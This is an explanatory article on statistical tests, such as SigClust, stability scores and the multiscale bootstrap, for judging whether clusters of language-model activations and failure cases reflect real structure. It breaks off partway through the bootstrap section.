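# Testing whether clusters of model activations and failure cases are real

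## What does it mean to say that a cluster is real?

Clustering divides a set of unlabeled items into groups so that items in the same group resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. Biologists cluster specimens to identify species, and companies cluster customers to segment a market. Researchers who study language models cluster activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally, and cases in which the model fails. They then name the groups and use the list of names as a taxonomy of what the model represents or how it fails.

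Clustering algorithms return groups whether or not the data contain any. *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2013) points out that a researcher can get any desired number of clusters, which may be a discovery or may be spurious. Statisticians have built several tests to tell the two apart, but the tests use different definitions of a real cluster. Much confusion about published taxonomies comes from mixing up these definitions.

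### What researchers cluster

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a vector of up to several thousand numbers, called an activation. A collection of activations forms a cloud of points in a space with one dimension for each number, and similar activations lie close together. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) sorts 3,894,453 token vectors from 3,000 documents into 64 clusters, gathers those into 12 larger groups, and has a language model name the clusters and the groups. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) instead groups written solutions, using one vector for each.

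Other work clusters a model's features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers treat each direction as a candidate feature, something the model may represent. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups these directions, once into 512 clusters and once into 768.

A failure case is one recorded instance of a wrong, unsafe or unwanted output. It is usually text, so an embedding model must first turn it into a vector (an embedding) that lies near the vectors of similar texts. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model describe each error, then embeds the description together with the question and clusters the results. It includes the description because embeddings of the question alone tend to group by topic. *FailureScope* (2026) looks at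 which of 18 models fail each task and reports that this pattern organises failures better than the task's wording does.

### How the algorithms form groups

In k-means, the researcher chooses the number of groups, k, in advance. The algorithm starts from k initial centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Each round lowers the sum of squared distances between points and their centres. The algorithm can stop at a local optimum, so researchers usually run it from several starting positions and keep the run with the lowest sum.

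Hierarchical clustering needs no k. In its common bottom-up form each point starts as its own group, and the algorithm joins the two closest groups again and again until one remains. A linkage rule defines how far apart two groups are; average linkage, for instance, takes the mean of all distances between a point in one and a point in the other. The record of the joins is a tree, the dendrogram. For five points on a line, at positions 1, 2, 6, 8 and 15, average linkage produces this one:

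```
10.75          ┌──────┴───────┐
 5.50     ┌────┴────┐         │
 2.00     │       ┌─┴─┐       │
 1.00   ┌─┴─┐     │   │       │
        A   B     C   D       E
        1   2     6   8       15
```

The numbers on the left give the distance at which each join happens. Cutting the tree at a height of 3 leaves three groups (A and B, C and D, E alone), and cutting it at 8 leaves two. Read from the top down, each join splits the items beneath it into two branches. Five points always take four joins, so the tree would have four splits wherever the points lay. Kimes, Liu and colleagues (2014) observe in *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* that the researcher still has to decide which splits to interpret.

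Density-based clustering instead defines a cluster as a connected region where points are dense. *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (McInnes and Healy, 2017) describes the usual algorithm, HDBSCAN. It estimates the density around each point from the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, and stretches the distances around points in sparse areas. It then builds a tree from the stretched distances, discards branches with fewer than a minimum number of points, and keeps the branches that persist over the widest range of densities. Points outside those branches count as noise. This is an advantage over k-means, which must assign every point to a cluster. But a finite sample from one smooth distribution also has dense patches by chance, and HDBSCAN gives no error rate for the branches it keeps.

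K-means will split data even when it contains no groups. If the data come from a single one-dimensional normal distribution centred at zero and k is set to 2, k-means cuts the data at zero and puts the two centres about 0.8 standard deviations to either side. This reduces the variance within clusters by 64%, according to a theorem of Huang and colleagues on the best two-way split of a normal distribution, which looks like a large gain in tightness. For a round normal cloud in 100 dimensions, the same theorem gives a reduction of just 0.6%. The amount of variance a split removes therefore means little without knowing how much k-means would remove from a structureless cloud of the same shape.

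The same goes for the silhouette, the score that researchers most often use to choose k. For each point it takes the mean distance to the nearest other group, subtracts the mean distance to the point's own group, and divides by the larger of the two, which gives a number between -1 and 1. For the bell curve cut at zero the average comes to about 0.55, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.5 as reasonable structure. A silhouette also needs at least two groups, so a search for the best silhouette can never return the answer "one". *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* searched from 5 to 12, which means that its clustering step had to produce at least five kinds of solution. (It checks the groups afterwards by separate means.)

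*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports a similar problem with real activations and retracts the size of an earlier result. K-means groups of token representations had appeared hundreds of times better separated than shuffled groups. But Gaussian clouds (normal distributions in many dimensions) with the same covariance and no linguistic content came within a factor of 1.1 to 1.75 of the real data. This comparison is strict because the clouds reproduce any spread that the real categories cause. Some learned structure therefore probably remains, but much less than the original ratio suggested.

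### The vocabulary of testing

Abrahao's Gaussian clouds serve as a null hypothesis, or null, which describes the data without the claimed structure. A test computes some measure of grouping on the real data and compares it with the values that the null produces. The p-value is the probability of a value at least as extreme as the observed one if the null is true, not the probability that the clusters are false. When no formula gives the p-value, a computer can simulate, say, 1,000 data sets from the null and cluster each the same way as the real data. If 20 of them are at least as tightly grouped as the real data, the p-value is about 0.02.

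Researchers reject the null when the p-value falls below a threshold they set beforehand, often 0.05. Rejecting a true null is a type I error, and the threshold sets the rate of these errors in a valid test. Power is the probability of rejecting the null when it is false in some particular way. It rises with the amount of data and the distance between the groups, so a failure to reject may only mean that the sample was small. For the simpler question of whether one model beats another on a coding benchmark of 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that an ordinary comparison needs a gap of about 11 percentage points to reach 0.05. Matching the models question by question and averaging over repeated answers reduces that to between 2 and 4 points.

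False positives (Type I errors) accumulate over many tests. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Statisticians call this chance the family-wise error rate (FWER), where the family is whatever set of tests the researcher declares. The crudest correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.0025, and keeps the FWER at or below 5% even when the tests are not independent. A dendrogram of 1,000 failure cases has 999 splits, so tests along the tree need their own correction.

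*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) retells a well-known example from neuroscience as a warning to AI researchers. In 2009 a team put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis of the time. The analysis found spots in the fish's brain that predicted the emotional content of the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of spots tested.

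### Four meanings of "real"

A low p-value is evidence against one particular null hypothesis, so what a rejection supports depends on what that null left out. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that a data set has no single true clustering, only clusterings that suit different aims. The paper lists 13 properties a researcher might want from a cluster, some of which conflict. Four ideas cause most of the problems with taxonomies of models.

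One meaning is that the data do not come from a single Gaussian distribution. SigClust tests this, and SHC (Significance of Hierarchical Clustering) applies the same kind of test to the splits in a dendrogram, from the top down. Standard selective inference, which corrects for finding the groups in the same data used to test them, also falls under this definition because it assumes Gaussian noise. The definition makes high-dimensional problems manageable, but it is narrow. Huang and colleagues accept that evenly spread or heavy-tailed data may fail to count as one cluster under it, even though nobody would see two clusters in a plot.

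Many people instead think of real clusters as two crowded regions with a thinly populated gap between them. Two distinct sources can leave no such gap, since an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same spread has only one peak until their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. The dip test measures how far the data depart from the closest single-peaked distribution, and Silverman's test measures how much smoothing it takes to leave one peak. *An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (2016) applies both to the distances between pairs of points. *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) finds a promising direction by running k-means with two groups on half of the data, then runs the dip test along that direction on the other half. Such tests can give evidence for a second peak but cannot rule one out, because, according to a proof Hennig cites,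 every distribution has near-copies with more peaks that no amount of data would distinguish from it.

Finding the same cluster in repeated samples is also only limited evidence that it is real. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) defines the instability of a clustering as the expected disagreement between the groupings of two samples from the same source. The multiscale bootstrap is a related resampling method. The survey includes a proof that if k-means always finds its best solution and that solution is unique, the clustering becomes perfectly stable in large samples, whether or not k is right. The bell curve cut at zero is an example, since every large sample yields nearly the same cut. In practice k-means does get stuck in different solutions, which von Luxburg thinks helps to expose a k that is too large, and an unstable grouping is suspect in any case.

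Finally, a cluster may correspond to a cause, or to a distinction that is useful for something. Taxonomies of failures usually aim at this. *ProbeLLM* (Huang et al.) defines a failure mode as a set of failures that share an error mechanism or underlying cause, but its clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense regions. The paper acknowledges that a dense region may contain several mechanisms, and compares failures at the region's edge with nearby successes to narrow it down. Evidence for a cause has to come from outside the clustered vectors, from known labels, interventions, or predictions about new cases.

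*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) provides an example of strong evidence that clusters are real. It trained small language models on a taxonomy and then clustered their representations of the entities in it. For one model, OLMo 2 1B, the clustering recovered the taxonomy's tree perfectly. It did not recover the tree from the same models before that training, so neither the clustering algorithm nor the shape of the representation space can explain the match.

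A distinction can also be present in a model and usable without forming clusters. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses the categories of moral foundations theory, such as care and fairness. Simple classifiers trained on the activations of OLMo-2 7B separated these foundations almost perfectly, but clustering the same model's activations barely recovered them. Agreement between the clusters and the foundations peaked at 0.032, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, and silhouette scores stayed between 0.06 and 0.08.

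| Meaning of "real" | What addresses it | The bell curve cut at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Not one Gaussian cloud | SigClust, SHC, selective inference | Not real |
| Separated by a region of low density | Dip test, Silverman's test | Not real |
| Reappears on resampling | Stability scores, multiscale bootstrap | Real |
| Corresponds to a cause or a useful distinction | Outside labels, interventions, predictions on new cases | Depends on what the numbers measure |

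### What varies when the model is fixed

All the statistical tests in the table assume that the data could have come out differently. This is natural for patients or plants, since another study would use different ones. A trained language model is a fixed function, so the same prompt should give the same activation every time, and it nearly does. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, changed the number of prompts that the hardware processes together, which alters the order of additions and hence the rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, at least 99.9% of the prompt activations of two models stayed identical to the last bit. In the coarser bfloat16 format, they moved by about 1%, and the ten nearest neighbours of a point overlapped by 95% between runs. Khatri concludes that this noise affects monitors based on clustering more than simple classifiers. The noise is still small, and it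 is not what people usually mean by sampling variation.

The sample of prompts does vary. If the claim is that a model's activations on mathematics problems form groups, the prompts must represent some wider population, and other mathematics problems from it should give the same groups. The 3.9 million token vectors mentioned above came from 3,000 documents, and tokens in one document share a subject and a style, so the number of independent observations is far closer to 3,000. Treating every token as independent would make almost any result statistically significant.

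Failure cases raise a further difficulty because researchers often search for them, and cases found this way are not a sample from any obvious population. The ProbeLLM search of Huang and colleagues, for example, chooses each new question based on earlier failures, and one of its two modes generates close variants of a question to fill in the area around it. Dense regions in the resulting embeddings may therefore partly reflect where the search was concentrated.

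Outputs vary as well. A model usually picks its next token with some randomness, so it may fail a question on one attempt and pass it on the next. Wang separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the draw of questions, and the two variances add up to the total. A claim about one fixed list of questions only has to account for prediction noise, but a claim about the ability the questions test must also account for data noise, which repeated runs on the same questions cannot reveal. When generated text varies between runs, its activations vary too. Khatri found that even without deliberate randomness, rounding alone had made two bfloat16 runs produce different tokens in 25% of cases by the twentieth token.

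The last source is training. A network starts from random weights, so another random seed gives another network. This matters for claims about language models in general, though not for claims about one particular model, and resampling prompts will not help with it. The tools used to study a model can also depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the seed on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, and just 30% of the features were shared. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, qualify that finding. They show that the features that fail to reappear individually have little effect on the model's predictions, and that together they reflect low-dimensional subspaces that do reappear. *PolyPythias* (2025) examines variation in the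 language models themselves. It provides ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and finds their training dynamics highly consistent apart from some outlier runs. A researcher can repeat a clustering across those ten runs without training new models, but at the size of a commercial model, each repetition would require a full training run.

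## How does SigClust test whether data contain more than one cluster?

SigClust divides the data into the two tightest groups it can find, then checks whether a single Gaussian cloud of the same size and shape would have split just as tightly. Liu, Hayes and colleagues designed it for gene-expression studies, which measure thousands of genes in perhaps a few hundred patients (*Statistical significance of clustering for high-dimension, low–sample size data*, 2008). A few hundred failure cases, each embedded as a vector of a thousand numbers, would also have more dimensions than samples.

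SigClust's null hypothesis is that the data come from a single Gaussian cluster, as defined earlier, which may be round or stretched. Shen, Bhamidi and Liu (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering with Multidimensional Scaling*, describe the alternative as a mixture of several Gaussians, while Huang and colleagues take it to be anything other than a single Gaussian. The calculation is the same either way, but a rejection supports only the broader alternative, because SigClust also rejects the null hypothesis for evenly spread data. Keefe and Marron (2023), in *Powerful significance testing for unbalanced clusters*, call SigClust strictly a test of Gaussianity, though one that is good at detecting clusters.

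### From the cluster index to a p-value

SigClust measures tightness with the cluster index (CI). This is the sum of squared distances from the points to the centres of their own groups, divided by the sum of squared distances from the points to the centre of the whole data set:

```
       Σ ‖x − m₁‖² over group 1  +  Σ ‖x − m₂‖² over group 2
CI  =  ─────────────────────────────────────────────────────
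                    Σ ‖x − m‖² over all points
```

Here m₁ and m₂ are the means of the two groups and m is the overall mean. The index falls as the groups become more compact or move farther apart. It is 0 if every point lies at its group's mean, and 1 if the two group means coincide. For the five points used earlier to draw a dendrogram (1, 2, 6, 8 and 15), the total sum of squares is 125.2. The best split separates 15 from the rest and gives a within-group sum of squares of 32.75, so the index is 32.75/125.2, or about 0.26.

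To find out whether an index is unusually low, SigClust takes five steps:

1. Run k-means with two groups (2-means) on the data and calculate the index.
2. Estimate how much the cloud of data varies along each of its own axes.
3. Simulate many data sets, typically 1,000, from a Gaussian cloud with those variances. Each has as many points as the real data.
4. Run 2-means on every simulated data set and calculate its index.
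5. Obtain the p-value from the position of the observed index among the simulated ones.

The fourth step makes the comparison fair by running 2-means on the simulated data too, since 2-means looks for a split of the real data with a low index. *Gaussian Mixture Clustering Using Relative Tests of Fit* (Chakravarti, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2019) describes the procedure as a version of the parametric bootstrap, which means that the simulations come from a distribution fitted to the data. The accuracy of the p-value therefore depends on how well that distribution fits.

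The last step, computing a p-value, can be done in two ways. The empirical p-value is the proportion of simulated indices that are at least as low as the observed one. With 100 simulations, it cannot distinguish values much below 0.01, and Kimes and colleagues, who apply the test down a dendrogram, note that this makes it uninformative for comparing several splits. The Gaussian-fit p-value uses a normal curve fitted to the simulated indices, whose distribution looks roughly normal, and is the area under that curve below the observed index.

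The empirical and normal-curve p-values can differ enormously. Keefe and Marron tested 551 kidney tumours with measurements of 12,478 genes, and the observed index was 11.8 standard deviations below the mean of 100 simulated indices. The empirical p-value is then below 1/101, whereas a normal curve gives about 2 × 10⁻³². A hundred simulations are too few to check whether the normal curve still fits that far into the tail, so its p-value is useful for ranking splits but should not be taken literally as a probability. Keefe and Marron report the number of standard deviations (the z-score) for ranking.

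A researcher can also supply the two groups, such as known diagnoses, instead of letting 2-means find them. Keefe and Marron call this the confirmatory mode and the usual procedure the exploratory mode. In confirmatory mode, 2-means still splits the simulated clouds, so to get a low p-value the supplied groups have to be tighter than the best split of a structureless cloud. A p-value close to 1 is therefore weak evidence that there is only one cluster. Even in strongly clustered data, assigning the points to groups at random would give an index near 1.

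### Why a list of variances is enough

The second step is difficult because a Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions has 1,000 means and 500,500 distinct variances and covariances, far more than 100 observations can determine. Liu and colleagues avoid estimating most of these parameters because the cluster index does not change when the data are shifted or rotated.

Shifting every point by the same amount also shifts the centres, so the distances in the formula don't change and the simulation can set the mean to zero. Rotating the cloud also preserves the distances, so the simulation can use a cloud whose axes line up with the coordinate axes. The covariances are then all zero, leaving only the variance along each axis. These variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, written λ₁, λ₂ and so on from largest to smallest. To simulate a point, the computer draws 1,000 independent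 normal numbers with variances λ₁, λ₂, …, λ₁₀₀₀.

This shortcut requires straight-line distance. Cosine similarity, which is often used for text embeddings, stays the same when the data are rotated but can change when they are shifted, because it measures angles from the origin. A researcher who clusters by cosine similarity and then runs SigClust on the raw vectors is testing a different kind of grouping from the one in the taxonomy.

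### The index of a single Gaussian cloud

The theorem of Huang and colleagues behind the earlier figures for the bell curve gives the lowest index that any two-way split of a Gaussian distribution can reach:

```
CI = 1 − (2/π) × λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)
```

The formula comes from calculating how much variance the best split removes. The total variance is the sum of the eigenvalues. Splitting the cloud reduces it by the average squared distance between the group centres and the overall centre, so the best split maximises this distance. The boundary between two k-means groups is always flat, and for a Gaussian cloud the best boundary passes through the middle at right angles to the longest axis. Along that axis, the split again cuts a bell curve at zero, so each group centre is √(2/π) standard deviations from the middle. Since the variance there is λ₁, the squared distance is (2/π)λ₁. Both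 halves still average zero along the other axes, so the split removes no variance there. Dividing by the total gives the formula. A boundary one standard deviation off centre would remove only 44% of the variance along the longest axis, while the central boundary removes 64%.

The index of a Gaussian cloud therefore depends only on the longest axis's share of the total variance. For a round cloud in 1,000 dimensions, the share is 0.1% and the index is 0.9994. If one eigenvalue is 100 and the other 999 are 1, the share is 100/1,099, or 9.1%, and the index falls to about 0.94. If one direction accounts for nearly all the variance, the index approaches 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, even though every one of these clouds is a single cluster.

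A long, thin cloud therefore looks clustered unless the null distribution is equally long. Keefe and Marron illustrate this with 60 points from a single stretched Gaussian and two outliers. 2-means cuts the stretched cloud roughly in half, which gives an index of 0.43. The correct split, which separates the outliers from the cloud, gives a worse index of 0.67.

The formula describes an infinitely large sample, and finite samples give lower values. Splitting 100 points at random into two groups removes on average 1/99 of the total variance, in any number of dimensions. The best split removes at least that much, so the index of 100 points cannot exceed 0.99, although the formula gives 0.9994 for the round cloud. SigClust avoids this problem by simulating as many points as the data contain instead of comparing the data with the formula.

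Shen and colleagues give a related limit for data on a line that are symmetric around zero: one minus the squared average distance from zero, divided by the variance. This makes it possible to see how much two real groups lower the index. For two equally large normal groups, each with a standard deviation of 1, it comes to 0.32 if the centres are 2 apart, 0.19 if they are 4 apart and 0.10 if they are 6 apart, compared with 0.36 for a single group. Groups that barely separate are thus hard to tell from one group without a large sample. (Evenly spread points give 0.25, which explains why SigClust rejects them.)

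### Estimating the eigenvalues

Because the p-value depends heavily on the longest axis's share of the variance, errors in the eigenvalues lead to wrong p-values. Huang and colleagues compare four ways to estimate the eigenvalues.

The simplest way to estimate the eigenvalues for the simulated clouds is to use those of the sample covariance matrix. With 100 observations in 1,000 dimensions, at most 99 of these can be above zero, so the variance of 1,000 directions is concentrated in 99. For a round cloud whose true eigenvalues are all 1, the largest sample eigenvalue is about 17, according to a result from random matrix theory that Huang and colleagues use. If one true eigenvalue is instead 10, its sample estimate is about 21, and if it is 100, the estimate is about 110. The total variance is still right on average, so these overestimates make the simulated clouds too elongated. Their cluster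 indices are then too low, which makes real clusters harder to detect.

Liu and colleagues originally used what Huang and colleagues call hard thresholding. It assumes that a few directions carry real differences and that the rest contain background noise with the same variance, σ². To estimate σ, it pools all the numbers in the data table and takes their median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect, rescaled to match the standard deviation of normal data. It then raises every sample eigenvalue below σ² to σ²:

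```
hard estimate = the larger of (sample eigenvalue) and σ²
```

This fills in the missing directions but leaves the inflated eigenvalues unchanged, so the total variance becomes too large. In the example with one eigenvalue of 100, raising about 900 zeros to 1 increases the total from roughly 1,100 to 2,000. The longest axis then has 110/2,000, or 5.5%, of the variance instead of its true 9.1%. This makes the null too round, with an index of about 0.965 according to the formula. An ordinary elongated cloud has a lower index, 0.94, so it looks clustered by comparison.

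Soft thresholding first subtracts a constant, τ, from each sample eigenvalue:

```
soft estimate = the larger of (sample eigenvalue − τ) and σ²
```

It chooses τ so that the estimates add up to the same total as the sample eigenvalues. But τ is the same for all eigenvalues and can be too large. With 100 observations in 1,000 dimensions, the formulas give a τ of roughly 14 or 15, while sampling inflates the largest eigenvalue by only 10 or 11. This does little harm to an eigenvalue of 100, which ends up at about 96, but it reduces an eigenvalue of 10 to about 6.5, which again makes the null too round.

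Hard thresholding mainly fails on very elongated clouds and soft thresholding on slightly elongated ones, so Huang and colleagues combine them. For each simulation, the combined method draws one set of standard normal numbers and scales it twice, once with the hard estimates and once with the soft ones. It clusters both versions and keeps the lower index. Comparing the observed index with these lower values makes the test at least as strict as with either method alone.

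### How often each method finds clusters that are not there

To measure the false positive rate, Huang and colleagues ran the test on 100 observations generated from a single Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions. They did this 100 times for each of 31 combinations of eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. In the rows below, one eigenvalue has the value shown and the other 999 are 1. Each entry is the number of runs, out of 100, with a p-value below 0.05. A correctly calibrated test would give about 5.

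| Largest eigenvalue | True eigenvalues | Sample | Hard | Soft | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 5 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 20 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 | 7 | 0 | 58 | 6 | 5 |
| 100 | 4 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

With one eigenvalue of 100, hard thresholding found clusters in every run although there were none. With one eigenvalue of 10, soft thresholding found false clusters in 70 runs. The combined method avoided both failures. Among the 31 settings, it did poorly only with an eigenvalue of 30, where 19 runs had p-values below 0.1 when about 10 should have.

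The zeros in the last column are a drawback, because a test that produces fewer false positives than the permitted 5% usually also misses real clusters. The zeros have different causes. For an eigenvalue of 10, the average combined p-value was 1.00, so the test was far too conservative. For an eigenvalue of 100, the average was 0.42, close to the ideal 0.5, but no run gave a p-value below 0.05, probably because the method estimates the eigenvalues from the same data that it tests. An unusually elongated sample then produces an equally elongated null, and the p-values bunch around the middle of their range.

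Researchers who use the standard software may not get the combined method. R Documentation's *Statistical Significance of Clustering*, the manual page for the sigclust package, lists the soft, sample and hard estimates, with soft as the default. It recommends the sample estimate for low-dimensional data and for cases where diagnostic checks fail. A significant result from the default settings on a few hundred high-dimensional vectors is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, particularly if the data are only slightly elongated. When there are far more independent observations than dimensions, the sample eigenvalues are accurate and the choice of estimate matters much less.

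In the column for the true eigenvalues, the simulations use exactly the distribution that generated the data, so about 5 runs in 100 should have p-values below 0.05. In the three roundest cases, 19, 27 and 17 runs did, too many to be chance. Huang and colleagues do not explain this. A poorly fitting normal curve is unlikely to be the main cause, because the average p-values in these cases were also far too low (0.19, 0.16 and 0.23). The observed indices must have been systematically lower than the simulated ones.

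Huang and colleagues also varied the number of long axes while keeping the sum of their variances at 1,000. The average p-value with true eigenvalues fell from 0.47 for one long axis to 0.35 for ten and 0.22 for a hundred. When many axes are equally long, many splits of the cloud are nearly equally good, and 2-means can easily stop at a mediocre one. The p-values would fall this way if the program searched the real data more thoroughly than the simulated data, for example by starting 2-means from more positions, though this explanation is a conjecture. Using the same number of starts, preferably a large one, for the real data and every simulation would guard against this problem. The R package's 2-means setting defaults to 1, which the manual says is for speed.

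### Which clusters SigClust can detect

Huang and colleagues tested power with equal mixtures of two Gaussians. In one experiment, the two groups differed by the same small amount in each of the 1,000 dimensions, and one dimension had a variance of 100. With a shift of 0.6 per dimension, the centres are about 19 apart, and all the methods detected the clusters. With a shift of 0.4, the centres are about 13 apart, and the combined method detected the clusters much more often than the sample estimate did. It also did better than using the true eigenvalues. In another experiment, the groups differed in only one dimension. The combined method performed about as well as using the true eigenvalues, while the sample estimate again missed the weaker signal.

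SigClust fits its null Gaussian to the whole dataset, so moving two groups apart also widens the null. If two equal groups have centres a distance a apart along one axis, the separation adds a²/4 to the variance along that axis. This is part of why clusters can be hard to detect, because the test can respond only to how much more tightly two separate groups split than a single Gaussian with the same variance.

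The original SigClust can also miss groups that do not differ along the data's longest axis. Chakravarti and colleagues constructed such a case, and Shen and colleagues repeated it with 100 points in five dimensions. The two groups were up to three standard deviations apart along one axis, but another axis had 400 times the variance. 2-means cuts the cloud across that long axis and mixes the two groups, and the original SigClust had little power to detect them. This is a concern for language models if a few directions in the activations have very large variance unrelated to the proposed categories.

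Shen and colleagues address this with a version based on multidimensional scaling, which places items in one or two dimensions while keeping the distances between them close to the originals. Their test calculates an index along each new axis and along the line that best separates the 2-means groups, then keeps the lowest value. It does the same for the simulated data. The test's power was close to 1 when the groups were three standard deviations apart. The eigenvalues are also easy to estimate with so few dimensions.

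This version needs only a table of distances, so researchers can use it when they have no vectors. Its result can depend heavily on the choice of distance. Shen and colleagues compared word counts from 296 chapters by Jack London and 55 by John Milton. With ordinary distances and the authors as labels, SigClust gave a p-value of 0.65, which is no significant evidence that the two authors formed separate clusters. They then applied the new version with the Canberra distance, which divides each difference between two counts by their sum, so that rare words matter as much as common ones. This gave a p-value of about 7 × 10⁻³⁷ for the same texts.

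SigClust can miss small clusters. The kidney data of Keefe and Marron include three tumours far from the other 548, possibly a rare subtype. Three points contribute almost nothing to the total variance, so separating them leaves the index close to 1, higher than any of the simulated values. The test would miss a rare but distinctive type of model failure for the same reason. Keefe and Marron propose a weighted index that divides each group's sums of squares by a power of the group's size, which gives small groups more influence. They also use this index to cluster the simulated data. With the weighted index, the test strongly supported the group of three. They suggest trying exponents of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 and using the one with the strongest z-score. Since that gives three chances of a false positive, the threshold for significance should be stricter than for a single test.

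With enough data, SigClust detects two clusters that are sufficiently far apart. Shen, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency of Lloyd's Algorithm Under Perturbations*, prove that the test is consistent for low-dimensional mixtures of two sub-Gaussian distributions, which have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. A test is consistent if its probability of rejecting a false null approaches 1 as the sample grows. Their analysis also covers data that are estimated rather than observed, such as the output of a dimension reduction, provided the errors are small. For the version of SigClust that uses multidimensional scaling, Shen, Bhamidi and Liu prove that the p-value tends to 0 for equal mixtures of two Gaussians in high dimensions, if the separation grows fast enough relative to the largest variance within the groups. Both results concern large samples and well-separated groups,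 so they do not establish how many failure cases a particular study needs.

### Two subtypes of breast cancer that do not form clusters

Huang and colleagues applied the test to 348 breast tumours with measurements of 4,000 genes. Researchers had already sorted the tumours into four subtypes: luminal A, luminal B, HER2 and basal. The tests used these known labels and took the subtypes two at a time. Four of the six comparisons gave these p-values:

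| Pair | Sample | Hard | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basal and luminal A | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻¹⁰ | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| HER2 and luminal A | 0.77 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.038 |
| HER2 and luminal B | 0.99 | 0.051 | 0.95 |
| Luminal A and luminal B | 1 | 0.89 | 1 |

The basal tumours test as a separate cluster whichever eigenvalue estimate is used. For HER2 and luminal A, the evidence for separate clusters ranges from none to overwhelming, depending on the estimate. The result also varied for two subtypes of brain tumour, mesenchymal and classical, where the p-value was 0.93 with the sample estimate and 0.00008 with the combined method. Researchers who publish a SigClust result therefore need to state which estimate they used.

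None of the methods separated luminal A from luminal B. Huang and colleagues say this suggests that the two are one subtype, but they also describe them as a single stretched Gaussian with an important clinical division inside it. The second description is better, because p-values near 1 are easy to get when the labels don't come from clustering the data.

Shen, Bhamidi and Liu obtained a similar result from another data set, with 97 luminal A and 54 luminal B tumours. SigClust with soft thresholding gave a p-value of 0.96 for the known labels. For groups found by 2-means, a fairer comparison, the p-value was still 0.57. Yet those groups matched the clinical subtypes for 81% of the tumours, whereas calling every tumour luminal A would have been right for only 64%. The gene measurements therefore differ between the subtypes, but SigClust could not distinguish the data from a single elongated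 cluster.

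## What does the multiscale bootstrap measure?

SigClust tests whether a split is tighter than a single Gaussian cloud would give. The multiscale bootstrap is for checking whether a particular group in a dendrogram is an accident of the measurements. Its null hypothesis is that the group would be missing from the tree if the researcher had unlimited measurements of the same items. Suzuki and Shimodaira implemented it for dendrograms in 2006 as pvclust, an R package.

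### Bootstrap support for evolutionary trees

Biologists reconstruct evolutionary trees from characters recorded for each species, such as the letters at particular positions in a DNA sequence. Felsenstein proposed a way to measure the uncertainty of these trees in *Confidence Limits on Phylogenies* (1985). The biologist keeps all the species but draws characters at random from the data, with replacement, until the new data set has as many characters as the old one. Some characters then occur several times and others not at all. The biologist builds a tree from the new data and repeats this process many times. The share of these trees that contain a given group is the group's bootstrap probability (BP), and Felsenstein treated 95% or more as statistically significant.

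Biologists soon argued about whether these percentages were too low. According to *Weighted bootstrapping*, Hillis and Bull claimed that they were consistently biased downward, while Efron and colleagues replied in 1996 that the bias can go in either direction, depending on the geometry around the true tree.

*The Problem of Regions* (Efron and Tibshirani, 1998) sets out that geometry. For clustering, the complete table of distances between the items can be treated as a single point in a high-dimensional space. Each possible group has a region in this space, containing every table from which the algorithm would produce that group. The observed point differs from the true point because of sampling error. If a group is in the tree, the observed point lies in its region, and the problem is how confident to be that the true point does too.

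Efron and Tibshirani work through a case in which the null region is a ball of radius 5 in four dimensions. The observed point lies 7 from the centre, with a sampling error of 1 in every direction. Only 1.2% of resamples drawn around the observed point land in the ball, but the p-value is 4.0%, so reading the bootstrap result as a p-value would understate it by a factor of more than three. The two numbers would agree if the boundary were flat. They differ because the resamples are centred on the observed point, while the p-value is the probability of data at least as far out as those observed if the truth lies on the boundary. The ball curves away from the observed point, so fewer resamples land in it than would cross a flat boundary. The curvature also makes data that far out more likely when the truth is on the boundary.

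The 1.2% is the Bayesian probability that the truth lies in the ball if every location was equally plausible beforehand. But Efron and Tibshirani call this assumption rather arbitrary, and assuming instead that every distance from the centre was equally plausible gives 4.1%.

### Distance and curvature

Two numbers are enough to correct most of the bias. The first is the signed distance, d, from the observed point to the nearest part of the boundary, in units of the sampling error. It is positive when the observed point is inside the group's region. The second is the curvature, c, of the boundary at that nearest part. A flat boundary has c = 0, and c is positive if the region bulges outwards. To a good approximation,

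```
bootstrap probability          =  Φ(d − c)
corrected confidence (1 − p)   =  Φ(d + c)
```

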